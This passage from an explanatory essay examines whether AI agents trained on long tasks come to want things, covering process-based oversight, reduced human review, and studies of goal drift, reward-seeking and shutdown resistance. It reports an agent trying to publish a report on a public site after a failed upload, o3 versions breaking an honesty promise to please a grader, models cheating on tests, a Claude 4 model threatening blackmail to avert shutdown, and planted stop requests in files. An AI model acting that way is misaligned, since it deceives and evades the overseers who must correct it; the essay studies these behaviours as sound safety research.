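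Byrnes expects an AI trained on approval to write increasingly elaborate justifications for its proposals. These would gradually become manipulative and, where auditors can't check them, false. He agrees with the scheme's supporters that this is much less dangerous than an AI manipulating people into helping it escape their control.

The AI may still come to want long-term results, however. To predict what an auditor will approve, it has to predict what its actions will lead to, since the auditor cares about that. An AI that comes to like certain long-term results will often earn good ratings for that reason, and training will then strengthen the liking. This would show only in an unfamiliar situation where pursuing the result it liked would not win the auditor's approval. Farquhar and colleagues also don't guarantee that MONA prevents long-term goals. It gives a model no incentive to plan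 past the current step, but the model might have goals from elsewhere and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later.

Byrnes returned to the subject when he voted against honoring *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in a review. He lists process-based training as one way an AI could want to finish a long task without wanting to act treacherously. He calls the idea sound in principle but doubts that it is practical. Another way he lists is for people to stay involved and not build AI that completes long tasks alone, despite the economic pressure to build it.

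### The pressure to review less

To estimate that pressure for the hospital, suppose the agent does an hour's worth of work in ten minutes. The 1,040 pieces then take it 173 hours, and the ten-minute reviews take another 173. A competitor who skipped the reviews would finish in half the time if the unreviewed work was good enough to use.

Companies are already reducing step-by-step review. In August 2026, Claude Code began making its automatic checker the default for individual and team subscribers, so users no longer have to approve each action in new sessions unless they have chosen otherwise. Anthropic reports that business customers who use this mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes, though keener users may also be more likely to adopt it. Nuro, one of these customers, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their finished changes in the morning. Anthropic still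 recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

MONA has the same problem during training, because a company that adopts it gives up measured performance to prevent mistakes it may not be able to detect. When asked in early 2025 why AI companies weren't already using the method, Shah declined to speculate about the companies but said there was little serious reward hacking to prevent at the time. By then, the core team had moved on to other work.

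When people review an agent's work the next morning instead of every hour, they still set the goal, but the agent decides how to pursue it overnight. A good reviewer can provide the foresight for a hospital's six-month project and keep it aimed at what the hospital needs. But the agent meets each obstacle before the reviewer does. In one session at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic checker blocked the attempt. If the only check had been a person's review at the end of the hour, the report would have been public before the reviewer saw it.

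## What experiments show about persistence, drift and reward-seeking

When people review an agent's work only in the morning, the results depend a lot on what the agent is inclined to do overnight. The people who argued over Soares's post disagree about what to expect.

Soares's argument implies that models able to finish longer tasks will steer more persistently, recovering from more setbacks and abandoning fewer jobs halfway. Christiano agrees that more powerful AI is more likely to want things, but doesn't think this has much to do with long tasks in particular. He thinks a system that gets high reward across a wide variety of contexts is particularly likely to want reward, or something that reliably went along with reward during training, and he expects this tendency to grow as models become more competent. Critics such as Turner, Belrose and Pope expect AI to succeed at long tasks without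 any standing goal.

An agent could persist at each job but drop it as soon as the instructions change, which would fit the predictions of both Soares and the critics. The sharper disagreement is about whether any aim carries over from one job to the next and, if so, whether long tasks or varied rewards produced it.

Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI couldn't do before it became "want-y", and guessed that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster. Another participant offered an example Soares had given elsewhere, which was to train a model only on data from before about 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it arrives at ideas that specialists reached much later. That tests original thinking more than persistence. People studying other questions ran most of the experiments that bear on these predictions.

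### Consistent mistakes and random ones

An AI that pursues the wrong goal should make mistakes that point in the same direction, while the mistakes of an AI with no stable goal should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study how models fail. They asked a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. For suitable measures of error,

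error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It runs from 0 to 1. A model that chooses the same wrong option every time scores 0, and one whose error comes entirely from inconsistency scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. They used four kinds of task:

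- multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, for which the models gave a probability for each option;
- SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software faults and unit tests check the result;
- questions about AI safety, some of them open-ended, for which the researchers measured only how much the meaning of the answers varied;
- an artificial task in which they trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

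In every setting, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers split each question's attempts at the median length. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than the shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. In the artificial task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

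Letting models reason more made most of them slightly more consistent. Averaging several answers helped more, for the same reason voting helped in the million-move puzzle, but an agent can't average actions it can't undo.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This seems to support the critics, because Soares's argument suggests that long work calls for behavior organized around a target, but in these experiments longer work came with less predictable results.

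The score describes only failures, however, and this matters a great deal for Soares's claim. Take a single pass-or-fail test that an agent passes with probability q. With squared error, which the researchers used for the coding tasks, the quantities are

- error = 1 − q,
- bias² = (1 − q)²,
- variance = q(1 − q),

so error-incoherence is simply q. An agent that fixes a fault in 95 attempts out of 100 scores 0.95, and one that fixes it in 5 scores 0.05. By Soares's definition, the more "incoherent" agent is much the better example of wanting, because it reaches the same outcome nearly every time. A model that improves from never passing a test to usually passing it also becomes more incoherent by this measure.

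This arithmetic doesn't account for the result about length, because two agents that each pass half of a set of tests can have very different scores. An agent that always passes the same half scores 0, while one that passes every test half the time scores 0.5. So the longer attempts were less predictable than shorter ones with similar accuracy. But the result compares longer and shorter work by the same model, while Soares compares models by how much they can finish. A model could get worse at staying on task as it works and still be far better at it than its predecessor.

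Bias and variance are also imperfect signs of having or lacking a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about chemistry probably has a false belief rather than a hidden aim. A mountaineer determined to reach a summit might fail once because of weather, once because of an injury and once because of a lost permit, and the failures would look random from the results alone.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that incoherence should be expected, because only a tiny share of the ways a complicated system could develop would optimize one fixed objective. But Belrose and Pope's point about addition applies here too, since training can find a solution that is rare among the possible ones.

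The researchers acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, and that they chose tasks where they believed training had not aimed the models at the wrong thing. This limits what the study can show about Soares's fears. If developers train a model on a badly specified objective, the researchers expect the resulting bias to dominate as the model improves, because its other errors will shrink and the bias won't. The study also used models from 2025, which could not finish the week-long projects that are now possible.

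### How fully a model uses its ability

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues applied their proposal for telling inability from lack of effort. They first tested models on subtasks, then estimated how well each would perform on the whole task if it fully used the abilities it had shown. In a hypothetical case, if a model's subtask results imply that it could complete 80 out of 100 jobs but it completes 60, it has used three quarters of its ability.

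"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that involved gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. The degree to which a model used its abilities was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from how well it performed. Prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference.

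These results count against the strongest version of Soares's claim, that ability and wanting are the same property. If they were, there would be no gap between them to measure. The weaker versions still stand, because a model that leaves much of its ability unused will finish fewer long jobs than an equally able one that doesn't. The consistency across tasks suggests that how hard a model tries is partly a trait of the model, although what it tries to do comes from the prompt.

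An agent can also work hard while gradually and quietly drifting from its assigned goal, which Chen and colleagues list among the characteristic failures of agents on long tasks. They define coherence as keeping one's actions consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan. This describes behavior within one attempt, so an agent could be coherent in this sense and still score badly on the measure in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which compares separate attempts.

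In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then put them in situations that pushed them toward competing goals. All the models drifted to some extent. The best agent, a scaffolded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. As their context grew longer, agents became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift.

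That tendency resembles the way models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. It fits the view that a prompted goal is one sentence in a text and competes with the rest of the text to influence the model. Such drift is poor evidence of a hidden standing goal, because the agent moves toward whatever its recent history suggests. It does show that keeping to a target is difficult for these systems. Soares would expect developers to improve this ability as they push for longer tasks.

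### Stopping with most of the job undone

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent test, measures what happens as a single job gets longer. It uses seven simulated businesses, including a factory, a finance department and a logistics operation. A program generates jobs by linking standard procedures, so that later activities use the results of earlier ones, compete for the same resources and sometimes have to be redone when circumstances change. Each job comes with a working solution, and the length of that solution, from 64,000 to a million tokens of commands and replies, is the measure of workload.

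The researchers ran five models on 1,050 jobs each. They measured the share of each job's goals that an agent met and how often it completed the whole job.

| Model | Goals met, smallest jobs | Goals met, largest jobs | Whole job done, smallest | Whole job done, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
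| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |

On average, the share of goals met fell from 90.4% to 46.8%. The limit on tool calls does not fully explain this drop, since each agent was allowed somewhat more calls than the known solution needed. Liu and colleagues looked at the runs in which an agent submitted a final answer that failed. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest jobs, and 54% on the largest, the agent had met less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of its calls left.

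This is close to the opposite of the stubborn machine in Soares's post. An agent determined to finish would presumably have used the rest of its calls. But the software condensed an agent's record into a summary whenever the record approached 200,000 tokens, so an agent on a large job may have lost track of what remained and believed it was done. It could still have used its tools to look up the state of the business, so at the least it didn't check carefully. Another possible explanation is that training taught the models that people like prompt answers.

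The agents that kept working also recovered less often on larger jobs. After failing a check, they passed it within their next seven tries 87.9% of the time on the smallest jobs and 73.0% on the largest. This difference compounds over a job. If ten goals each fail a check once, and the recoveries are independent, an agent with the higher rate would recover on all ten about 28% of the time, and one with the lower rate about 4%.

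Extra calls also helped less on large jobs. For runs that had hit a failure, the researchers compared the share of goals met after as many calls as the known solution used with the share met at the full call limit. The share rose from 61.0% to 88.6% on the smallest jobs, but only from 51.2% to 56.9% on the largest. More persistence alone would therefore not have been enough for most of the large jobs.

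Some agents met most of the separate goals in a job but failed the job as a whole. In the finance department, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of goals on the largest jobs but completed none of them. In the business that ran social-media campaigns, an agent could run a supplied script correctly and still have its output rejected, usually because it used the wrong earlier results or ignored how many messages an audience had already received. The narrow competence that context-bound heuristics provide would produce this pattern, because each procedure would work but nothing would ensure that the results fit together.

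The results across the five models give some support to the correlation in Soares's title. Grok 4.6 completed by far the most large jobs, and its recovery rate fell the least, by 8.4 percentage points compared with 22 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But five models are too few to establish a trend, and an agent that recovers from failures will finish more work almost by definition. The results give little support to the critics' prediction of success on long tasks without a standing goal, because success was rare on the largest jobs and the researchers didn't test what the agents would do under different instructions.

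### Teaching a model what its grader likes

Christiano's prediction requires a different test. Agent A's record was ambiguous because a model that wants to please its grader (the automated process that scores its work) behaves exactly like one that wants to do what its developers intended, until those two goals conflict.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research found a way to tell them apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

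1. They wrote two sets of artificial documents. In one set, the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, they reversed the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set, so that the copies came to hold opposite beliefs about the grader.
3. They gave both copies the same task, with no mention of these preferences in the prompt.
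4. They compared what the copies did. The more their behavior followed their beliefs about the grader, the more reward-seeking the model.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. One model, shown that a grader and a user had different tastes, wrote that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

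The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model had explicitly promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
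| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could evidently be very honest or very dishonest, depending largely on what it believed about the grader. It often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. In coding tasks, the researchers gave the copies opposite beliefs about the grader's style preferences, such as whether it preferred double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers, its choices changed little, so training had not just made the model more likely to act on anything in the documents.

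Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to game tests. The average shift in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the trained version.

These results fit Christiano's prediction better than either of the others. The preference for whatever the grader rewards carried over from honesty to quotation marks, so it meets the definition of a standing goal, at least across the tasks tested. It also appeared where persistence was irrelevant. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that a grader was rewarding even ones, and the model gave an even one. The researchers picked that transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common the behavior is.

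The critics could point out that the standing goal may itself depend on context. Højmark and colleagues say that a model might rely on simple habits in ordinary chat and think about graders only in agent work that resembles its training. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. The effect also varied between tasks. The models tested were unfinished versions of o3, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

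Adding variety to training worked in the coin game, but it may not help if a model learns to seek reward. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will score as well as a model with the intended goal, so training won't push it toward that goal. Tests of good behavior also become less informative, because the model may treat them as another grader.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) was a first attempt to repeat the finding on another model. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and the effect did not appear. This was a training-course project, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or Olmo may have learned too little about graders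 to be influenced by them. Any of these explanations would be consistent with Christiano's prediction, and comparing only two models isn't enough to tell which is right.

### Why varied training might favor a general strategy

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well on almost every task. Some researchers have tried to express this intuition mathematically.

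Evolutionary biologists have an equation for how a trait spreads. In its simplest form, the Price equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z̄ is the average level of the trait, Δz̄ is how much it changes in one round of selection, w is success and w̄ is average success. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive if success and the trait tend to go together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of the model's actions. A separate trait that went along with quality became more common although nothing rewarded it, and one that went along with poor quality became rarer.

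An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that involves thinking about the grader rises to 11.8% after one round and about 50% after 12 rounds. The share would stay at 10% if thinking about the grader brought no advantage. If the model never thought about the grader, training would have nothing to strengthen, which might be one reason for a result like Olmo's.

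*Physics of RL* uses a simplified model of training to show how the variety of tasks affects which habits spread. In each attempt, the AI system uses either a skill specific to the task or a habit of reasoning about the grader. Whichever it uses improves with practice, and some of the improvement carries over to similar tasks. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a skill specific to that task can get 10,000 rounds of practice. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds, each specific skill gets at most about 10, but a habit that helps with every task can still get practice from all 10,000. So if reasoning about the grader gives some advantage and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, enough variety will make it dominant in this model. The rarer the habit is at first, the more variety this takes.

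The essay acknowledges that this leaves out a lot. For instance, it assumes that when a model gets better at doing a task directly, it doesn't also get better at doing that task while reasoning about the grader. It also notes that even endless training need not produce a reward-seeker, since a model could in principle memorize a good action for every situation. One reader objected that knowing what a grader rewards is useless without the skill to produce it. If a model has to learn each specific skill anyway, reasoning about the grader may be extra work with little benefit.

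Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a more formal account of how traits spread. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure which pressures during training make a trait more or less common, which the researchers checked against real training runs. Such measurements could help test the prediction in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

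This prediction is close to Christiano's and offers a mechanism for it. Task length isn't part of the prediction, but long tasks could still matter indirectly, because each one contains many different obstacles and so adds variety.

Reward-seeking is only one of the strategies that work across tasks. Another reader of *Physics of RL* remarked that arithmetic also carries over well, as do following instructions carefully and looking for ways around obstacles. If varied training favors all of these, it will produce models that are more persistent and easier to redirect, along with any tendency to please the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that many different motivations could earn the maximum reward in training, and that seeking reward itself is not special among them. It is far from certain, the essay argues, that any of these motivations will arise, because developers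 can change which ones earn the most. One technique is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly permit a behavior that the grader rewards by mistake, so that a model can earn the reward without learning to go against its instructions.

### Separating long tasks from varied ones

None of these studies can settle the disagreement between Soares and Christiano, because the factors they disagree about have changed together. Developers who want a model to do longer tasks usually give it more reinforcement learning on more kinds of work, which also makes it more competent. In the o3 results, for example, the later versions had received more training of every sort, so the rise in reward-seeking might have come from longer tasks, greater competence or more practice at being graded.

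A better experiment would vary the length of tasks and hold the rest fixed. Researchers could start with four copies of one model and 50 kinds of obstacle. They would train one copy on long jobs, each with 50 obstacles in a row and a single reward at the end. A second copy would face the same obstacles as separate short jobs, with a reward for each. They would train the other two copies in the same two ways, but with only 5 kinds of obstacle, repeated many times.

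The copies trained on short jobs would get 50 times as many rewards and would probably learn faster. The researchers would therefore hold competence fixed by comparing versions of the copies that did equally well on single obstacles none of them had seen before. Everitt and colleagues' method of measuring skill on subtasks would suit this step.

The researchers would then give all four copies the same unfamiliar jobs. They would record how often each copy recovered from a failed check and how often it stopped early with tool calls remaining. They would also change the instructions partway through, and use contrastive documents to measure how much each copy adjusted its behavior to suit its grader.

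If Soares is right, the copies trained on long jobs will persist more, however many kinds of obstacle they trained on. If Christiano is right, the copies that met 50 kinds of obstacle will be more inclined to seek reward, whether their jobs were long or short. The critics would accept a difference in persistence, but they would expect every copy to switch to the new job when the instructions change and to care little about what its grader likes. Soares and Christiano could both be right, with long tasks making an agent try harder and varied tasks determining its ultimate goal.

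Length and variety can't be separated completely. Fifty unrelated obstacles would make a long job only in a trivial sense, and once the obstacles depend on each other, the job has coordination problems that no short job has. SkillHorizon's generator would help separate them, because it can lengthen a job by adding activities built from the same procedures, and its seven businesses provide a natural way to vary the kind of work.

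Experiments on this scale are feasible, at least with simpler systems. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and observed the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. *Physics of RL* proposes similar work with language models. Researchers would give a model a head start in reasoning about graders, train it on single environments and then on groups of them, and measure whether this reasoning takes over more easily in the groups. This would test only the effect of variety, so testing the effect of length would require more runs. A negative result from a small model could also be misleading. If Olmo 3 showed no effect because it had too little training, four lightly trained copies might all show equally little reward-seeking.

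## Whether an agent that finishes tasks would resist being stopped

Soares doubts that a very persistent agent would always stop when asked. If it did, few people would worry about it. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* ends with a scenario in which developers train an AI to get past obstacles, then give it problems so hard that it has to grow smarter and invent new tools. They discover that it is pursuing neither the target they trained it on nor the one they asked for. When they try to shut it down, Soares writes, "that's just another obstacle, and you're just another wrench".

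### From obstacles to people

MIRI illustrates the inference with an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way blocks the ball just as a wall does, so an AI that is good at getting around walls also has a reason to get around the person. It doesn't need to fear death to avoid being stopped, because an AI is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running. MIRI applies the same reasoning to attempts to correct an AI. If developers replace its goal, the old goal will usually be less likely to be achieved, so an AI pursuing the old goal would try to prevent the change. The general idea, called instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals make the same subgoals useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

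Resistance would matter less if the AI were aiming at exactly what people wanted. Soares thinks this very unlikely. Citing human evolution as an example, he expects training to produce "a tangled web of correlates", meaning targets that went along with the intended one during training. An agent trained to repair software might similarly end up aiming for passed tests, and nobody would notice until it found a way to pass them without repairing anything. The reward-seeking versions of o3 show that training can produce such a correlate, but not that the correlate will usually be dangerous.

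### What else has to be true

An agent could be excellent at removing obstacles and still stop when told to. That skill would lead it to resist only if it kept its target after being told to stop. When someone tells Agent A to stop adding up sales, stopping becomes its job, and it no longer has the earlier target. Agent B, which appears to have a standing goal, might carry on. An agent between these two might rank its original request above later ones, or doubt the authority of the person telling it to stop. It could then refuse to stop in the middle of a job without having a goal of its own, but the refusal would end when the job did.

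To resist being stopped, the agent also has to know about the interruption in time to act. A language model runs only when the scaffold calls it, so it cannot respond if an operator halts the scaffold between calls. The agent would have to foresee the halt and act earlier. This becomes more plausible as agents get better at long tasks, because those tasks partly require anticipating problems.

Finally, the argument that an agent would resist shutdown requires that nothing else it wants outweighs finishing. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual case for resistance omits this premise. Staying in operation may help with one of an agent's goals and hurt another, such as respecting what people prefer, so the argument needs assumptions about which goals the agent has and how much weight it gives each.

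Thorstad examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can block its shutdown button, leave it alone or press it. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably block the button. As an invented example, suppose finishing a job is worth 1 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0. If the agent leaves the button alone, there is a 30% chance that someone presses it, so the expected value is 0.7. Blocking reduces the chance to 5% and raises the expected value to 0.95. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. If it disliked tampering by more than 0.25, the gain from blocking, it would leave the button alone.

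*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper closer to Soares's side, defends the incentive, arguing from logic alone that stopping an agent early makes it achieve less of any goal that requires it to keep operating for some time. But the paper concedes that we can't predict what the agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

A request to stop can also change what the agent prefers. Thorstad's dog likes to eat things it finds on walks, but it drops them when asked. An AI might likewise prefer to keep working unless someone tells it to stop. It might also treat the request as evidence that something is wrong. Suppose the agent in the example concludes from the request that carrying on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which it values at −20. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the agent would rather shut down. If it put the chance of disaster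 below about 5%, it would carry on.

This helps only if the agent cares about avoiding the disaster, and it might not if Soares is right that training tends to produce the wrong targets. Thorstad answers that an AI that sometimes fails to do what people want is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. I think that is a fair criticism of the theorem, but it leaves open how a much more capable system would weigh such a warning.

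Some researchers try to remove the incentive altogether. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in small grid games to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one example, an agent can press a button that extends the game from 2 steps to 5, which lets it collect a second coin. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button. An agent with no preference about length extends the game only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad considers this a large sacrifice for safety. It could be especially large on long jobs, where an agent may need to ask for more time or computing power to finish.

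### The stadium builder

*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution*, a 2025 post, objects to the argument's step from finishing tasks to resisting people. It begins with a deliberately silly inference about how many children a stranger has. The answer is a whole number that a computer can store in 32 bits, and almost all such numbers are greater than a million, so the stranger probably has more than a million children.

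The mistake is to replace a specific fact, that the number counts someone's children, with a vaguer fact that follows from it, and then reason only from the vaguer one. The post calls this diagnostic dilution. It does no harm when the lost detail is irrelevant. For example, inferring that Bob can probably prescribe Ozempic because he can prescribe medicine leads to a true conclusion if Bob is a doctor, but a false one if he is a vet.

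The post's main example is an AI that builds football stadiums, and it argues against inferring that this AI would probably try to eliminate agents that threaten it. The inference starts from what the job requires. The AI would have to cope with unreliable suppliers, negotiate with planners and spend its resources on the stadium and not on a statue out front, so it would behave in goal-directed ways. By instrumental convergence, goal-directed systems often try to eliminate agents that threaten them. But we concluded that the AI is goal-directed by imagining what it takes to build a stadium, and the inference ignores that the same exercise shows it doesn't take eliminating anyone. The objection resembles Christiano's charge of equivocation, but the shift here is between groups of systems, from stadium builders to goal-directed systems in general, and not between meanings of "want".

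The post's author accepts that further premises could support the conclusion. If the stadium builder were under attack, it might have to remove threats, although an AI that fights off hackers need not fight off its legitimate owners. Alternatively, a capable AI with some features of a goal-directed agent might acquire the rest through generalization. The author doubts this, because developers could probably get a stadium builder without needing it to generalize that far. They might combine AI lawyers, builders and managers that had each worked well on smaller projects, or train one system in an accurate simulation and watch how it behaved.

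The author also points to AI coding systems, which seem motivated to produce code that passes its tests and sometimes cheat to do so. If they wanted this in a broad sense, they might also talk users into easier specifications or discourage strict testing. The author had used these systems a lot and had never seen them do either. One person's experience is limited evidence, but it bears on the relevant question of how far a want extends beyond the situations that produced it.

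### How unusual the finishers would have to be

In the comments, a reader worked out what has to be true for the lost detail to matter. The same calculation applies to resisting a stop. Let

- Y mean that a system acts in goal-directed ways,
- X mean that it finishes long tasks, which on Soares's account makes it one of the systems in Y,
- A mean that it resists when people try to stop it.

Then

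P(X | Y) ≤ P(not A | Y) / P(not A | X).

Suppose that 95% of goal-directed systems resist being stopped, but only 10% of those that finish long tasks do. Then finishers make up at most 0.05 / 0.90, or about 5.6%, of goal-directed systems. Out of 1,000 goal-directed systems, only 50 don't resist. Since 90% of the finishers are among those 50, there can't be more than 55 finishers.

The reader defended MIRI by arguing that systems that finish long tasks are the standard example of goal-directed systems, so it would be strange if they made up only 5% of the group. If they made up 80% of it, and 95% of all goal-directed systems resisted being stopped, then at least about 94% of those that finish long tasks would resist too.

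The author replied that instrumental convergence is a claim about all imaginable agents, of which only a tiny fraction complete any particular task. On that reading, the 5.6% figure is not a problem for the claim. The author added that dangerous agents may typically finish long tasks, even if systems that do so aren't typically dangerous.

I think the bound mainly shows how much the argument depends on the 95% figure. If Y covers only the systems people actually build, and most of those are finishers, nobody can know that 95% of Y resist being stopped without first knowing how many finishers do. If finishers made up 80% of Y and 10% of them resisted, at most 28% of Y could resist. The claim about Y would depend on the claim about finishers, so it couldn't be used to prove the claim about finishers.

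Other readers thought the example was too easy. People already know how to build stadiums and can check the result, which is why developers could divide the job among predictable systems. To eliminate all disease, an AI might have to start other AIs and build components that nobody had planned, and developers might have no simulation good enough to train it in. Even a stadium builder would meet squatters, dishonest contractors and malicious regulators, so it would need some ability to deal with hostile people. Specifying whom the AI may oppose gets harder as the work becomes less familiar. The author answered that ending disease would still consist of very good science, negotiation and office politics, and would not require eliminating threatening agents. The readers' objection is a good reason to doubt that developers would know how such a system behaves, but a weaker reason to expect it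 to resist being stopped.

Another reader distinguished tasks that end from open-ended goals. A stadium builder is finished when the stadium opens, but an AI that wanted to maximize a stadium's income would never be finished. It might gain by making its tickets the world's currency, and a shutdown at any point would be too early for it. The author objected that the original premise was about what the AI does, whereas the reader was assuming what it wants. The objection is correct, but companies do assign work with no natural end, such as increasing a website's revenue, and an agent that kept such a target as a standing goal would always lose something by being stopped.

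Instrumental convergence may also predict the behavior of some agents better than others. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents will seek power, but that it may predict little unless we know an agent's final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It would therefore be of little use in predicting how today's coding agents behave, and more useful for the far more capable systems that MIRI has in mind.

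### Byrnes's three ways out

In his review of Soares's post, Byrnes accepts that an AI that gets around obstacles might also try to get around programmers who want to shut it down, and that it might want something its programmers didn't intend. He denies that this proves disaster will follow, and lists three ways to avoid it.

An agent that aims to finish its task could still accept being stopped if a second aim, such as acting with integrity, outweighed the first. Someone who badly wants to sell a house can still tell a buyer about the damp. But the second aim has to outweigh the first even when the first is strongest, and developers have to instill it through the same kind of training that Soares thinks gives AI the wrong aims.

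Another possibility is that the want doesn't extend to new situations. An AI might get past familiar obstacles to reach its target and still not find treachery attractive when it first has the chance. Byrnes gives approval-based training as an example.

By contrast, Krakovna and Kramár, whose model Thorstad discusses, suggest that a trained AI would tend to avoid being shut down. They assume that training makes an AI behave well in the situations it has met, but leaves it equally likely to have learned any set of values consistent with that behavior. In a new situation, there may be one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, so most of those sets of values would favor carrying on. Thorstad replies that few people have come across an unattended albino snake, but most wouldn't steal one, because they have learned about theft in general. Similarly, an AI that has learned not to steal a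 garden snake probably won't steal an albino one.

By the same reasoning, an AI that has often practiced stopping on request should usually do so in unfamiliar circumstances too, which is a good reason to include many such requests in training. But if the AI had learned only that its grader rewards stopping, it might carry on once it believed nobody was grading it.

The last option Byrnes gives is to keep people involved and not build AI that completes long tasks alone. If an agent can't start the next stage without a person's approval, the project stops when that person does nothing. The agent would have to take some step to continue, and a reviewer might notice it. An agent that works all night continues by default, so someone has to notice a problem and then get the agent to stop.

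### What agents do when someone tells them to stop

Some models have resisted shutdown in experiments. Thorstad recounts one in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist in some situations, but thinks single scenarios like this are poor evidence of how often they would resist in others.

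*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested the behavior much more widely. The researchers cut off records of agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone stopping, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from a trusted operator. The records came from two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Seven models each received six versions of the request at ten points in 50 records from each source, for a total of 63,000 tests.

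The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models could not verify the request, and a third set in which an unauthorized stop request was hidden in a file or search result that the agent read during its task. An agent should ignore such requests, since otherwise anyone who can edit a file can halt its work. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench.

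| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
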